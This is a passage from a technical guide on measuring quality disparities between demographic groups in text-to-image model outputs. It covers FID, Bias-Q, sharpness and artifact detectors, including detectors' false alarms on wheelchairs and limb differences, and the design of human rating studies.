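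A separate FID for each group also needs a separate set of real photographs, matched for group, pose and background. If the photographs of young women are studio portraits and those of wheelchair users are snapshots taken outdoors, the two scores will differ even if the generator draws both groups equally well. Auditors are unlikely to find thousands of photographs of, for example, elderly women repairing bicycles in garages, but they can at least test the reference sets by scoring other real photographs of each group against them. If real photographs of elderly women score 40 and real photographs of young women score 30, a ten-point gap between the generated sets could come entirely from the references.

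FID is also too high in small samples. Even if the generated images came from the same distribution as the photographs, the mean of n images would miss the true mean by an average squared distance of Tr(Σ)/n, and errors in the covariance add more. A group with 800 images will therefore tend to score worse than a group with 980. Using the same number of images for each group helps, but the error also grows with Σ, so a group with more varied images still gets a larger penalty. The invented audit has 1,000 images per term, which is too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for 2,048 numbers.

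Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, used far fewer images. They compared 100 per profession with 10,000 faces from the FairFace dataset and averaged the results over six professions. Their method for balancing genders in Stable Diffusion v2.1 lowered FID from 259.36 to 226.13, which they took as a sign of realism. But FairFace contains real faces chosen for racial balance, so FID can fall because a generator shows a more even mix of people, even if no single picture becomes more realistic. All groups also share one score, so it can't show whether quality differs between them.

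FID rose from 275.13 to 303.99 with a different prompt template. That comparison may not be sound either, because the baseline row is labelled version 2.1 but has the same six figures as the version 1.5 row in another of the paper's tables.

Kim and colleagues and *LightFair* also report the Inception Score, which is higher when the classifier is confident about each image and its predictions vary across images. Their scores lie between 1.2 and 1.5, close to the minimum of 1. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, which has almost no categories for people, so on portraits the score probably depends more on clothes and props than on faces.

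### Newer distances and nearest neighbours

Kernel distances avoid some of FID's problems. They use a function k that measures how similar two images' embeddings are, and calculate

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, x and x′ are two real photographs, y and y′ are two generated images, and E is the average over all pairs. If the two sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is 0. Kernel Inception Distance (2018) applies this formula to Inception embeddings, and CMMD (2024) applies it to CLIP embeddings. Neither assumes that the embeddings follow a normal distribution, and the usual estimator is correct on average even for small samples, though any single estimate may be noisy. Both still need matched photographs, and any demographic biases in CLIP can also affect CMMD.

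Nearest-neighbour measures separate realism from variety. The software draws a sphere around each real photograph's embedding, with a radius equal to the distance to its kth nearest neighbour among the other photographs. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere. Recall is the share of real photographs that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated images. A generator that produces the same flawless portrait 1,000 times could have a precision of 1 and a recall near 0.

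The spheres are larger when there are fewer photographs, because the photographs are further apart. With 5,000 photographs of young women and 500 of wheelchair users, a poor image of a wheelchair user is more likely to land inside a sphere, and the generator will seem better at drawing wheelchair users than it is. The auditor should use the same number of photographs for each group, and a similar range of scenes.

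### Sameness within a group

Mucher and colleagues treat varied output from the same prompt as part of image quality, so they measured how similar each group's images were to one another. Their homogeneity gap is the average cosine similarity between images in a group, minus their average similarity to other groups' images. They calculated it with CLIP embeddings, which reflect the whole picture, and with embeddings from a face-recognition model.

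Mucher and colleagues found that images their classifier labelled as Black were the most alike in all three generators tested. In Flux Schnell, the gap for those faces was 0.110. Results for other groups varied with the generator and the embedding. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the facial gap was 0.107 for white people and 0.065 for Asian people. The gap for Asian people was larger, at 0.088, when measured on whole pictures with CLIP, so Mucher and colleagues suggest that the similarity lay in the style of the pictures.

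In Imagen 4 Fast, faces with skin lightness (L*) below 40 had an average pairwise similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for faces between 40 and 55. Only 40 of Imagen's images were that dark. They form 780 pairs, but each image appears in 39 of them, so the effective sample is much smaller than 780. The difference was smaller in Flux Schnell, where the average was 0.342 for the darkest faces and 0.251 for the lightest.

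Images of a group can be nearly identical and still have high fidelity. Ten very different portraits with malformed hands would have a lower homogeneity gap than ten nearly identical, flawless ones, despite being worse pictures. The gap also depends on the other groups' images. If the average similarity is 0.40 within a group and 0.30 between groups, the gap is 0.10. If the other groups' images then change so that the similarity between groups falls to 0.20, the gap doubles, even though the first group's images haven't changed.

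The prompts in this audit named no race either. They gave an occupation, a place or a surname, and a model sorted the resulting people into groups. Only 172 of Imagen's roughly 15,000 images were classified as Black. If most of those came from a few prompts, they would look alike partly for that reason. The face-recognition model could also be worse at telling darker faces apart, which would bias the measurement.

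Swapped prompts name the demographic group, so the images don't need to be sorted by group. In the invented audit, an auditor could measure how similar the 20 images of "a Black woman" in each scene are to one another, do the same for "a white woman", and average each group's results over the 50 scenes. Real photographs of both groups, run through the same embedding model, would show how much similarity to expect. The auditor should report any similarity above that level as a lack of variety, separately from defects.

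### What Bias-Q measures

Several recent papers on debiasing report Bias-Q, a measure of quality differences from *LightFair*. For one profession and a set A of groups, it is

Bias-Q = 2 / (|A|(|A| − 1)) × Σ |qual(aᵢ) − qual(aⱼ)|

The sum covers every pair of groups once, and qual(aᵢ) is the CLIP score of the images that show group aᵢ. If three groups score 30, 29 and 27, the differences are 1, 3 and 2, and Bias-Q is 2.

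*LightFair*'s equation for equalized quality uses prompts that name a group, but Bias-Q uses neutral prompts. The generator receives "Photo portrait of a doctor, a person", and a classifier then sorts the people in the images into groups. The Bias-Q values quoted earlier, 1.90 for Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 2.31 for FinetuneFD, therefore compare images of men and women generated from neutral prompts. The earlier account was wrong to describe them as comparing images for "a male doctor" and "a female doctor".

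Because every group's images share the same text, Bias-Q avoids the text confound described under alignment scores. But CLIP may associate the word "doctor" with men and so give a lower score to an excellent picture of a woman. The score also hardly reacts to malformed hands. Bias-Q therefore measures prompt alignment more than rendering fidelity. Because it takes absolute differences, it also doesn't show which group did worse.

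Uneven group sizes can also raise Bias-Q. Stable Diffusion v2.1's gender skew of 0.85 means that, on average, about 92 of every 100 images show one gender and 8 show the other. Suppose both genders have the same true average score and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 92 and 8 images, chance alone would give an average Bias-Q of about 0.59. With 50 of each, it would be about 0.32. A method that only evens out the group sizes would therefore also appear to reduce the quality gap.

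Kim and colleagues report that their method lowered Bias-Q for gender from 1.84 to 1.40. But another of their tables, which tests parts of the method separately, lists 1.06 for the unmodified model and 1.44 for the full method. Whether the method narrowed or widened the gap depends on which baseline is right. In the same table, a partial version of the method raised Bias-Q to 5.76 while FID improved from 246.61 to 236.38, so overall FID can improve even as the gap between groups grows. Kim and colleagues also excluded images without a detectable face from the fairness measures, which could hide the worst failures.

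*LightFair*'s own method reduced Bias-Q to 0.99 for gender and 1.06 for race. However, the method trains the generator's text encoder to equalise distances in CLIP's embedding space, and Bias-Q is also calculated with CLIP. Ratings from people or from an unrelated model would be stronger evidence that the pictures themselves became more equal.

### Scores for single images

No-reference quality scores need no real photograph for comparison. Older ones, such as BRISQUE and NIQE, measure how closely an image's local patterns of light and dark match those of ordinary photographs, and they respond to blur, noise and compression. An image can match these patterns and still show a hand with an extra thumb. According to *HandEval* (2025), a study of generated hands, existing quality scores perform poorly on hands because they assess the image as a whole, while hands usually occupy only a small part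 of it.

Aesthetic predictors estimate how much people would like a picture. *LightFair* uses one trained on human ratings, with features from CLIP's image encoder, and a second model that scores visible artifacts. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, FinetuneFD's gender debiasing lowered the aesthetic score from 4.78 to 4.38 and raised the artifact score from 2.65 to 2.86, where higher means more artifacts. Both changes are larger than the reported spreads, so retraining probably harmed the images. The scores are averaged over all the images, so they don't show whether images of men or of women lost more quality.

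An aesthetic score is hard to interpret for swapped prompts because the human ratings used to train the predictor reflect lighting, composition and taste as well as technical quality. If raters preferred pictures of young people, the predictor could learn to give images generated for "an elderly woman" lower scores even when they have no defects.

Face-quality scores were designed for face recognition. MagFace, from 2021, is a recognition model trained to give longer embeddings to faces that are easier to recognise, and it uses the embedding's length as the quality score. Faces that are blurred, turned away or partly covered score lower than sharp faces seen from the front.

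Face-quality scores based on how easily a face can be recognised can penalise a group for its pose or framing. If the generator shows women who use wheelchairs full-length and other women from the waist up, the wheelchair users' faces will have fewer pixels and probably lower scores. An unnaturally smooth face may still score well because it is easy to recognise. The auditor should compare faces of similar size and angle, and report the difference in framing separately.

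Images in which the software finds no face also need to be checked. Suppose it finds a face in 980 of the 1,000 images of "a young woman" and 900 of the 1,000 images of "an elderly woman", and the average quality of the detected faces is the same. In the other 120 images, the generator may have smeared some faces beyond recognition or shown the women from behind. Somebody has to look at those images before the auditor can report that there is no quality gap.

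### Why sharpness scores mislead

Blur seems easy to measure without a trained model. A common method compares each pixel's brightness I with its four neighbours:

L(x, y) = I(x+1, y) + I(x−1, y) + I(x, y+1) + I(x, y−1) − 4I(x, y)

L is large at edges and close to zero in smooth areas. The sharpness score is the variance of L over the picture, and blurring lowers it. Another method adds up the picture's high-frequency energy, which comes from rapid changes in brightness.

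Both depend on what the picture shows. Multiplying every brightness value in an area by some number multiplies the variance of L by the square of that number. If two equally sharp patches of skin have texture that varies by 10% around their average brightness, the variation is 20 units on lighter skin with an average of 200 and 8 units on darker skin with an average of 80. The lighter patch scores (20/8)² = 6.25 times as high, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the generator blurs darker skin.

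Tightly curled hair has more fine edges than straight hair, so it can raise a score based on fine detail, and wrinkles can do the same. If a generator smooths away half of an elderly woman's wrinkles, her face may still score higher than a young woman's, and the flawed image will appear to be the better one. *LightFair* treats the demographic attribute in a prompt as high-frequency information. On that view, a score based on fine detail will change whenever the demographic term does.

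Dividing the variation in each area by its average brightness removes the effect in the skin example. The auditor can also measure sharpness on parts of the scene that should be the same for every group. If the bicycle is equally sharp in both sets but the face is blurrier in one, there may be a real problem with the faces. The auditor can also blur sharp photographs of each group by the same amount to see what score each group gets at a known level of blur, then compare each group's generated images with the scores for that group's blurred photographs.

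### Detecting artifacts

Artifact detectors look for specific defects. In the Rich Human Feedback project (2024), people marked implausible areas in about 18,000 generated images, and a model was trained to predict a heatmap of such areas in new ones. *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images* (2025) introduced Distortion-5K, a set of about 5,000 normal and distorted human figures with the distorted regions marked. Typical faults include extra hands, missing fingers, deformed feet and body parts that merge.

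A heatmap makes it easy to check which parts of an image the model flagged, but its total area is a poor measure of how bad the image is. A slightly odd face in a close-up can cover more pixels than a badly mangled hand in a full-length picture. Counting separate defects avoids giving extra weight to groups that the generator tends to show in close-up.

*Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (2024) introduced the detector HADM, which draws boxes around badly formed body parts and also reports extra or missing ones. The paper presents it as working on images from generators it wasn't trained on. Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026), in *ArtifactLens*, tested it on five collections of labelled images and found mixed results. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (here, the share of flagged images that really have an artifact) with recall (the share of images with artifacts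 that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

HADM scored 0.865 on test images from its own collection, 0.810 on a newer set that included images from FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 0.611 on images from the video generator Pika.

Simply asking a general-purpose model whether it sees any artifacts works badly. GPT-4o flagged only 13.5% of the images that had artifacts, although 80.7% of the images it flagged did have them. An auditor using it this way could find few defects in any group and conclude that there was no gap between groups.

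ArtifactLens improves on this by giving each type of defect its own set of instructions and labelled examples. It crops the image around the relevant body parts, asks about each crop, and flags the image if any answer is yes. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, average recall rose from 43.5% to 90.6% and F1 from 0.560 to 0.817, the best result in the comparison.

That F1 is less impressive than it seems, because a detector that flagged every image would average about 0.81 at the artifact rates the paper lists for the five collections, which are 65% to 71%. The paper's text instead gives a range of 50% to 70% for the test sets, and flagging everything would score lower at the lower rates. F1 also doesn't count the clean images that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. If two thirds of the images have artifacts, a recall of 90.6% and a precision of 75.5% imply that the detector flags roughly 59% of the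 clean ones.

False alarms at that rate would hide most of a real gap. Suppose 10% of one group's images and 20% of another's have artifacts. The detector would flag about 62% of the first group's images and 65% of the second's, shrinking the ten-point gap to about three. An auditor can adjust the instructions so that the detector flags fewer images, but should measure how many clean images it flags in each group before relying on it.

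Labelling some of the audit's own images makes this possible. With 400 labelled images for training and 200 for validation, ArtifactLens still had an average F1 of 0.744. For each new image, it retrieves ten similar labelled examples, half of them with artifacts. Burgess and colleagues found that choosing these examples in closely matched pairs helped. If no labelled image shows a wheelchair user, the examples retrieved for an image of one may all show people standing. The labelled set should therefore include both clean and defective images of every group in the audit. Labellers will not always agree, especially on small or partly hidden hands.

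### Bodies that a detector may treat as defects

A detector for missing limbs may flag an accurate picture of someone with a limb difference. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) contains written rules for a model to decide whether an image is distorted. One rule counts an image as distorted if "required limbs are absent". Others cover joints at implausible angles and limbs that merge into clothing, furniture or other objects. Applied literally, the rule on absent limbs would count an accurate image of a woman with one arm as distorted. A prosthetic leg could look like an implausible joint, and legs partly hidden by a wheelchair could look as if they had merged with furniture.

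*Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* strongly discourages using HADM on photographs of real people, particularly those with unusual health conditions or physical characteristics, because the results could be inappropriate. Generated pictures of such people raise the same problem. It isn't clear whether anyone has tested how often artifact detectors wrongly flag limb differences, prostheses or wheelchairs as defects, so an audit that includes disability terms needs its own test.

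One way is to have disabled reviewers choose 200 defect-free generated images of women using wheelchairs and 200 of women carrying backpacks. If the detector flags 60 of the wheelchair images and 24 of the backpack images, its false alarm rates are 30% and 12%, and an 18-point gap in the main audit could come entirely from the detector. The auditor can run the same test with limb differences and prostheses. A generator that draws wheelchairs badly may not produce 200 defect-free images. Photographs taken with the subjects' consent for this purpose could supply the rest, though a detector may behave differently on photographs, and the warning about HADM still applies.

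### A defect checklist

People can count defects directly if they have clear rules. The table lists faults described in *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, *HandEval* and *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images*. It also includes exceptions for real differences between bodies and adds a row for mobility aids and tools.

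| Part | Count as a defect | Don't count |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Extra, missing or fused fingers; an extra hand | Fingers hidden by a tool; a hand difference named in the prompt |
| Face | Smeared or misplaced features; eyes that don't match | Wrinkles, scars, facial paralysis |
| Limbs | Extra or detached limbs; a limb that fades away; impossible joints | A limb difference named in the prompt; a prosthesis |
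| Boundaries | Skin that merges with clothes, furniture or another person | Legs behind part of a wheelchair |
| Skin and hair | Patches of abnormal texture; hair that turns into background | Vitiligo, psoriasis, thinning hair |
| Aids and tools | A wheelchair with a missing wheel; a cane that passes through the hand | An unfamiliar but workable design |

If an image shows a person with one arm and the prompt doesn't mention a missing arm, the generator may have made a mistake or may have depicted someone who has one arm. If the sleeve or shoulder is drawn cleanly, the reviewer can mark the image as uncertain, and the auditor can report the results with and without these images. If the prompt asks for a woman with one arm and the image shows two normal arms, the error is a failure of term adherence, not an artifact.

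For each body part, the reviewer should also record whether it is visible. Suppose that 1,000 images of "a young woman" show 1,600 hands, 240 of them malformed, and 1,000 images of "an elderly woman" show 900 hands, 180 of them malformed. The young women have more malformed hands per image (0.24 against 0.18) because their hands are visible more often, even though a smaller share of those hands is malformed (15% against 20%). The auditor should report both rates, because the first measures how many defects users see and the second measures how well the generator draws hands.

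## Collecting human ratings

People can judge things that automatic measures miss, such as whether a wheelchair could roll. But raters have preferences and biases, and a badly designed survey can produce a gap in ratings between demographic groups even when the images are equally good.

### Separate questions

As with automatic scores, a single question such as "how good is this image?" would mix different faults together, so the auditor should ask separately about realism, defects, prompt alignment and stereotypes. For the prompt "a photo of a garage where an elderly woman is repairing a bicycle", the questions could be:

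| Topic | Question | Answers | Text shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | How much does this look like a real photograph? | 1 to 5 | None |
| Defects | Which body parts or objects are badly drawn? | Checklist | None, then the full prompt |
| Scene | How well does this show someone repairing a bicycle in a garage? | 1 to 5 | Shared text |
| Term adherence | Does this show an elderly woman? | Yes, no, can't tell | Full prompt |
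| Stereotype | Do these 20 images rely on a stereotype? Which one? | Yes, no, unsure, and a comment | Full prompt |

Raters answer the realism question first, without seeing the prompt, because a rater who knows the prompt asked for an elderly woman may give a lower realism score if she looks 40. Hiding the prompt causes a different problem for some disability terms, because a rater who doesn't know the prompt asked for a woman with one arm may report the missing arm as a defect. The auditor can ask about defects, then reveal the prompt, let raters change their answers, and keep both sets of answers.

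The scene question uses "someone", as in the automatic checks. Raters can answer "can't tell" because a forced answer about a smeared face is only a guess. The auditor should report how often raters chose this option for each group.

Raters often need to see several images to notice a stereotype. An elderly woman in a cardigan is unremarkable in one image, but becomes a pattern when she appears in 20 out of 20. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started from 17 stereotypes that disabled people had identified in earlier research. They separated those that a single image can show, such as a superhero pose, from those that appear only across a set, such as a disproportionate focus on wheelchairs.

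### Order of images

Raters get tired and their standards drift, so if they see all the images of elderly women last, the effect of fatigue could be mistaken for an effect of age. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of how image-editing models handle national cultures, randomized the order of the prompts, the position of the images in each row and the order of the models.

An audit of swapped prompts should also show each rater only one image from each matched set. A rater who sees the same garage twice, once with a young woman and once with an elderly one, will probably guess the purpose of the survey and may adjust their scores. In the invented audit, each rater could see each of the 50 scenes once, with the six demographic terms spread evenly across the scenes. Every rater then scores every group, so a strict rater lowers all the averages by about the same amount.

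### Rating scales and paired choices

Rating each image separately on a scale shows how good the images are, as well as which group's images were rated higher. However, scores often bunch near the top, which makes it hard to tell good images from excellent ones.

With paired choices, the rater picks the better of two images. This can reveal small differences, and the auditor doesn't have to compare every pair. The Bradley–Terry model estimates a strength θ for each image such that

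P(i beats j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

An image whose θ is 0.5 higher than another's should win about 62% of their comparisons. 3,000 images form almost 4.5 million pairs, but the model can rank the images from comparisons of a small fraction of those pairs.

When raters compare images from swapped prompts, they may choose the person they prefer instead of the better picture. An early study of race and image quality had this problem.

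### Race and perceived quality in GAN faces

For *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained the face generator StyleGAN2-ADA on three sets of 12,000 photographs, in which 80%, 50% or 20% of the people were labelled Black and the rest white. StyleGAN2-ADA is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator. The trained generators took no text prompts, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled the perceived race of each generated face.

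The workers also chose which of two faces was more likely to be fake. They made 54,000 comparisons of 3,000 generated faces, with three workers answering each question. The researchers included ten test questions in each batch, asked each one twice, and discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than eight right or answered inconsistently. They did not collect the workers' demographics.

White faces made up 48.4% of the top quarter of the ranking and 15.2% of the bottom quarter. Black faces made up 26.3% and 32.1%, respectively. When workers instead judged single images as real or fake, the results showed no clear difference between races, so the result depended on the format of the question.

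Maluleke and colleagues then ran 1,700 comparisons between real photographs of Black and white people. If the photographs were equally good and the raters had no racial preference, the raters should have favoured each group half the time. The table also shows results for generated faces, calculated from the study's counts of comparisons between a white and a Black face from the same generator.

| Source of the two faces | White face preferred |
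|---|---|
| Generator trained on 80% white faces | 60.4% |
| Generator trained on equal numbers | 59.5% |
| Generator trained on 80% Black faces | 54.7% |
| Real photographs | 55.2% |

For the generator trained mostly on Black faces, the preference was no larger than for real photographs. For the other two generators, it was four or five points larger, which may reflect a real quality disparity. The margins of error are two or three points even assuming independent comparisons, and the comparisons weren't fully independent because the same faces and workers recurred.

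It isn't clear that an auditor should subtract the 55.2% baseline. If the workers simply preferred white faces, subtracting it removes their bias. But the photographs of Black people may have been worse, perhaps because of the cameras, as Maluleke and colleagues suggest. A generator that copied those faults would produce worse images of Black people, and subtracting the baseline would hide a real disparity.

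The comparison also leaves out many of the worst images. Workers chose "cannot determine" for the race of 41.1% of the faces in the bottom quarter, compared with 2.8% in the top quarter.

The study gives some support to the idea that uneven training data causes quality disparities. Eight of the ten highest-ranked white faces came from the generator trained mostly on white people, and seven of the ten highest-ranked Black faces came from the one trained mostly on Black people. This is partly because each generator produced more faces of the race it was mostly trained on. After adjustment for this difference, the advantage almost disappears among the top 500 faces of each race.

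An auditor can use paired choices without asking raters to compare people from different groups. Each pair could show a generated image of an elderly woman and a photograph of a real one, and raters could be asked, "Which is more likely to be computer-generated?" If raters spot the generated image 90% of the time for elderly women and 75% for young women, the generated images of elderly women are less convincing. The comparison still requires photographs of similar quality for each group.

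### Ratings of faces from Stable Diffusion

Rosenberg and colleagues used rating scales to study two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Realistic Vision, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. They ran three surveys, one on faces Realistic Vision generated from ordinary names and one on each model's faces generated from celebrity names. They dropped Stable Diffusion 2.1's faces for ordinary names because the model couldn't generate the same person consistently.

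Each survey used 120 faces, 15 for each of the eight combinations of sex and ethnicity. The researchers edited each face in five ways, to make the person look older or younger, smile, wear sunglasses or have facial hair. This gave 600 pairs of an original and an edited face. In each survey, 85 participants judged 21 pairs each, so each pair received about three ratings. Participants said whether the two images showed the same person, and used 5-point scales to rate how well the edit followed its instruction and how good each image was.

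The table shows the average quality of the original faces.

| Group | Realistic Vision, ordinary names | Realistic Vision, celebrities | Stable Diffusion 2.1, celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 4.463 | 4.253 | 4.121 |
| Black | 4.401 | 4.240 | 4.149 |
| Indian | 4.394 | 4.045 | 4.112 |
| White | 4.515 | 4.097 | 4.039 |
| Female | 4.428 | 4.166 | 4.112 |
| Male | 4.459 | 4.140 | 4.099 |

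Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for ordinary names, people rated white faces highest and Indian faces lowest. For celebrities, white faces came third of four with Realistic Vision and last with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The paper's summary that people rated images of majority groups higher therefore fits the results for ordinary names but not those for celebrities.

The researchers tested for differences between groups with a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The differences were significant at the 5% level in both Realistic Vision surveys (p = 0.031 for ordinary names and 0.0005 for celebrities) but not in the Stable Diffusion 2.1 survey. The low score for white faces in that survey is therefore not evidence of a disadvantage.

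Even the significant results may be weaker than they look. Each original face appeared in five pairs and so received about 15 ratings. Each ethnicity therefore has nearly 450 ratings, but of only 30 different faces. If one face has a smeared eye, all 15 of its ratings will tend to be low. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no adjustment for repeated ratings of the same face. If they treated the ratings as independent, the p-values are too small, and the result with p = 0.031 might no longer be significant after a correction (such as the clustered standard errors in "Estimating the gap and its uncertainty").

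Participants also saw every original beside an edited version, and a mediocre face may look better next to a bad edit.

The faces for ordinary names weren't a fair sample of the generator's output, either, so the ratings don't show how people would judge the images a user would have received. The researchers removed faces by hand when different names produced people who looked too alike, or when one name produced several different people. This left 450 of the 800 faces. Four or five of the five versions remained for most East Asian and Indian women, but only one or two for most white and Black men.

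Editing lowered quality much more for some groups than for others. For Realistic Vision's celebrities, the average score for white faces fell by 0.592 points, from 4.097 to 3.505, while the score for Black faces fell by 0.085, from 4.240 to 4.155. The gap between them grew from 0.14 to 0.65. Participants judged 51.2% of the edits to white faces correct, compared with 80.7% for Indian faces. In the other two surveys, the largest loss for any ethnicity was 0.195, so the loss for white celebrities may be specific to those names or to the editing settings. The differences in quality loss were statistically significant for both Realistic Vision surveys but not for Stable Diffusion 2.1 (p = 0.488).

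Women's faces lost more quality than men's in all three surveys. One possible reason is that one of the five edits added facial hair. The instructions were to ignore violations of social norms, but some participants may still have marked down a woman with a beard. Separate results for each edit would help to settle this.

### How many raters, and how well they agree

Asking more people to rate an image reduces the effect of any one person's taste. But for measuring a gap between groups, it is usually better to spend the extra ratings on new images. Suppose quality varies between images with standard deviation σ_q, and ratings of the same image vary with standard deviation σ_r. With n images and k ratings each, the variance of a group's average is roughly

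σ_q² / n + σ_r² / (nk)

If σ_q is 0.5 and σ_r is 0.8, then 1,000 ratings give a standard error of 0.043 when spread over 200 images and 0.030 when spread over 1,000 images.

The auditor still needs several ratings of some images, because one rating per image is not enough to measure agreement or confirm a defect in a particular image. The invented audit could use 200 images per term with five ratings per image, for a total of 6,000 sets of answers. If each rater sees 50 images, the audit needs 120 raters.

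The simplest measure of agreement is the share of images on which two raters give the same answer. This can be misleading when one answer is rare, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

In a study by Mack and colleagues, two researchers coded images for four groups of disability stereotypes. For imagery of healthcare or death, they agreed on 90% of the images, but kappa was only 0.37. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 84%. If both coders used the label equally often, each applied it to about 9% of the images, and the other coder agreed on fewer than half of those. For the other three groups, kappa was between 0.74 and 0.79.

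The auditor can use Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement when there are more than two raters or some ratings are missing. Its version for ordered scales treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5. The auditor should calculate agreement separately for images of each demographic group, because raters may agree less about people or equipment they rarely see.

Raters who share a bias can agree perfectly and still give unfair ratings. For example, if they all prefer young faces, their ratings can show a gap in image quality between age groups that doesn't exist.

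### Who should rate the images

In Rosenberg and colleagues' surveys, 53% to 66% of the participants were white, at most 1.2% were East Asian and at most 2.5% were South Asian, so almost nobody who rated the Indian or East Asian faces belonged to those groups. This mismatch may not matter much when raters look for an extra finger, but it matters more when they judge whether clothing is wrong or a face is a caricature.

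In *Exposing Blindspots*, 17 experts rated only images of their own country. There were three experts each for China, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, and two for India. The experts scored image quality and cultural representation from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

Local experts can recognize errors that outsiders would miss, but this design makes it hard to compare countries. The paper's table of final scores and percentage changes implies that unedited images averaged about 4.0 for the United States and 3.0 for India across five models. The images of India may have been worse, or the two Indian experts may have been stricter than the three American ones. The table may also contain errors, since it shows scores for India falling by about 20% on average after repeated editing, while the paper's text gives 49.5%.

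These scores by country are probably the closest recent equivalent to Rosenberg and colleagues' ratings by ethnicity. They cover generators such as Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but the images include food, buildings and wildlife as well as people. Castleman and Korolova's raters judged images of people from similarly recent models, but rated only the people's apparent age.

An auditor can get the benefits of both approaches by recruiting raters from every group in the audit and having each rater score images of every group. If elderly and young raters both score the images of elderly women lower, the gap is less likely to come from unfamiliarity with older faces. If only the young raters do, the auditor should report the two results separately instead of averaging them.

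### What disabled people notice

Mack (2024), in *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, held eight focus groups with 25 disabled people, who discussed images from text-to-image models. The participants found that the models kept repeating reductive archetypes of different disabilities. The 17 stereotypes that Mack and colleagues later worked from came from this study. They sorted the ones visible in a single image into four groups:

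- images that invite pity, with people who look sad or in pain
- extraordinary or extreme images, such as bionic bodies and superheroes
- medical settings and imagery of death or the afterlife
- errors in assistive technology, including equipment that is drawn or used wrongly, or that gets more attention than the person

Automatic scores could miss all four. Suppose the prompt is "a woman who uses a wheelchair" and the image shows a sad woman alone in a hospital corridor. A detector would find the woman and the wheelchair, an artifact model would find ten normal fingers, and the CLIPScore would probably be high. A detector that only checks for a wheelchair would also pass one with no way to steer or stop.

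*Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models (2026)* describes research in which participants with a range of disabilities noticed that assistive technology was sometimes more visible than the person in generated images. An object detector might give such an image a higher confidence score for "wheelchair" because the wheelchair is large and clear.

*Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations of Disability, Health, and Accessibility* (2025) had 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs write and edit their own prompts. The images revealed harms in which disability intersected with race and class. An audit that uses only the prompt "a woman who uses a wheelchair" could miss these harms, and wheelchair users might not word the prompt that way. Disabled people can therefore help write the prompts as well as rate the images.

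Raters without this experience may prefer the stereotype. Mack and colleagues showed images of disabled people to 103 participants with varying familiarity with disability, and asked how likely they would be to use each image in a presentation. Many wanted the person to "look" disabled, and some would accept a stereotype if it made the disability visible. If an auditor asks such raters how well a picture matches "a disabled woman", the stereotyped images may score higher, much as traditional clothing raised the alignment scores for nationalities.

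The instructions also affect ratings. Participants who read a one-page guide to disability stereotypes became less likely to choose the stereotyped images. An auditor should therefore give every rater the same guidance and publish it with the results.

Disabled people don't all agree about these images, and Mack reports tensions between participants' views. Using a wheelchair also doesn't give someone special knowledge of hearing aids. If six of ten disabled raters object to an image, the auditor should report the split and the raters' reasons, because a majority vote would hide the disagreement.

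### When automatic scores disagree with people

Automatic scores are much cheaper than surveys, but they often don't match people's judgments. Rosenberg and colleagues compared participants' answers with three embedding-based scores using Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings match. Two of the scores estimate how similar the original and edited faces are, and their correlations with whether participants saw the same person ranged from 0.107 to 0.245. The correlation between the third, the directional CLIP score, and the correctness of the edit ranged from 0.091 to 0.348.

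These low correlations are about identity and editing, so they don't show how well CLIPScore measures prompt alignment or how well any score measures realism. With about three ratings per pair, the human answers were also noisy, which lowers the correlation even for a good score.

In *Exposing Blindspots*, the human quality score had a correlation of 0.42 with CLIPScore and 0.78 with an aesthetic predictor. Over five rounds of editing, the human score fell by 44.2% on average while CLIPScore rose slightly, so an auditor who relied on CLIPScore would have missed the decline. But the human score combines image quality with cultural representation and leaves out prompt alignment, which CLIPScore is meant to measure. The 0.78 may also overstate how useful the aesthetic predictor would be for swapped prompts, because repeated editing made many images obviously worse, and it is easier to agree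 about a ruined image than about a slightly blurred face.

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) collected paired comparisons on a public website. Visitors saw up to four images from each of two models for the same prompt about an occupation, and voted separately on bias, image quality and prompt alignment. They could also choose "tie" or "both are bad". The site recorded 459 comparisons between five models, with three votes in each.

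Visitors ranked FLUX.1-dev first for image quality and DALL-E 3 last, with fitted ratings of 1176 and 868. On the usual Elo scale, that difference means FLUX.1-dev should beat DALL-E 3 about 85% of the time. Yet DALL-E 3 had the best FID of the five models. MagFace, the face-quality score, was highest for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and lowest for FLUX.1-dev and Midjourney v6.1, the two models visitors liked most. On alignment for English prompts, Playground v2.5 had the highest CLIP score, but visitors ranked it fourth.

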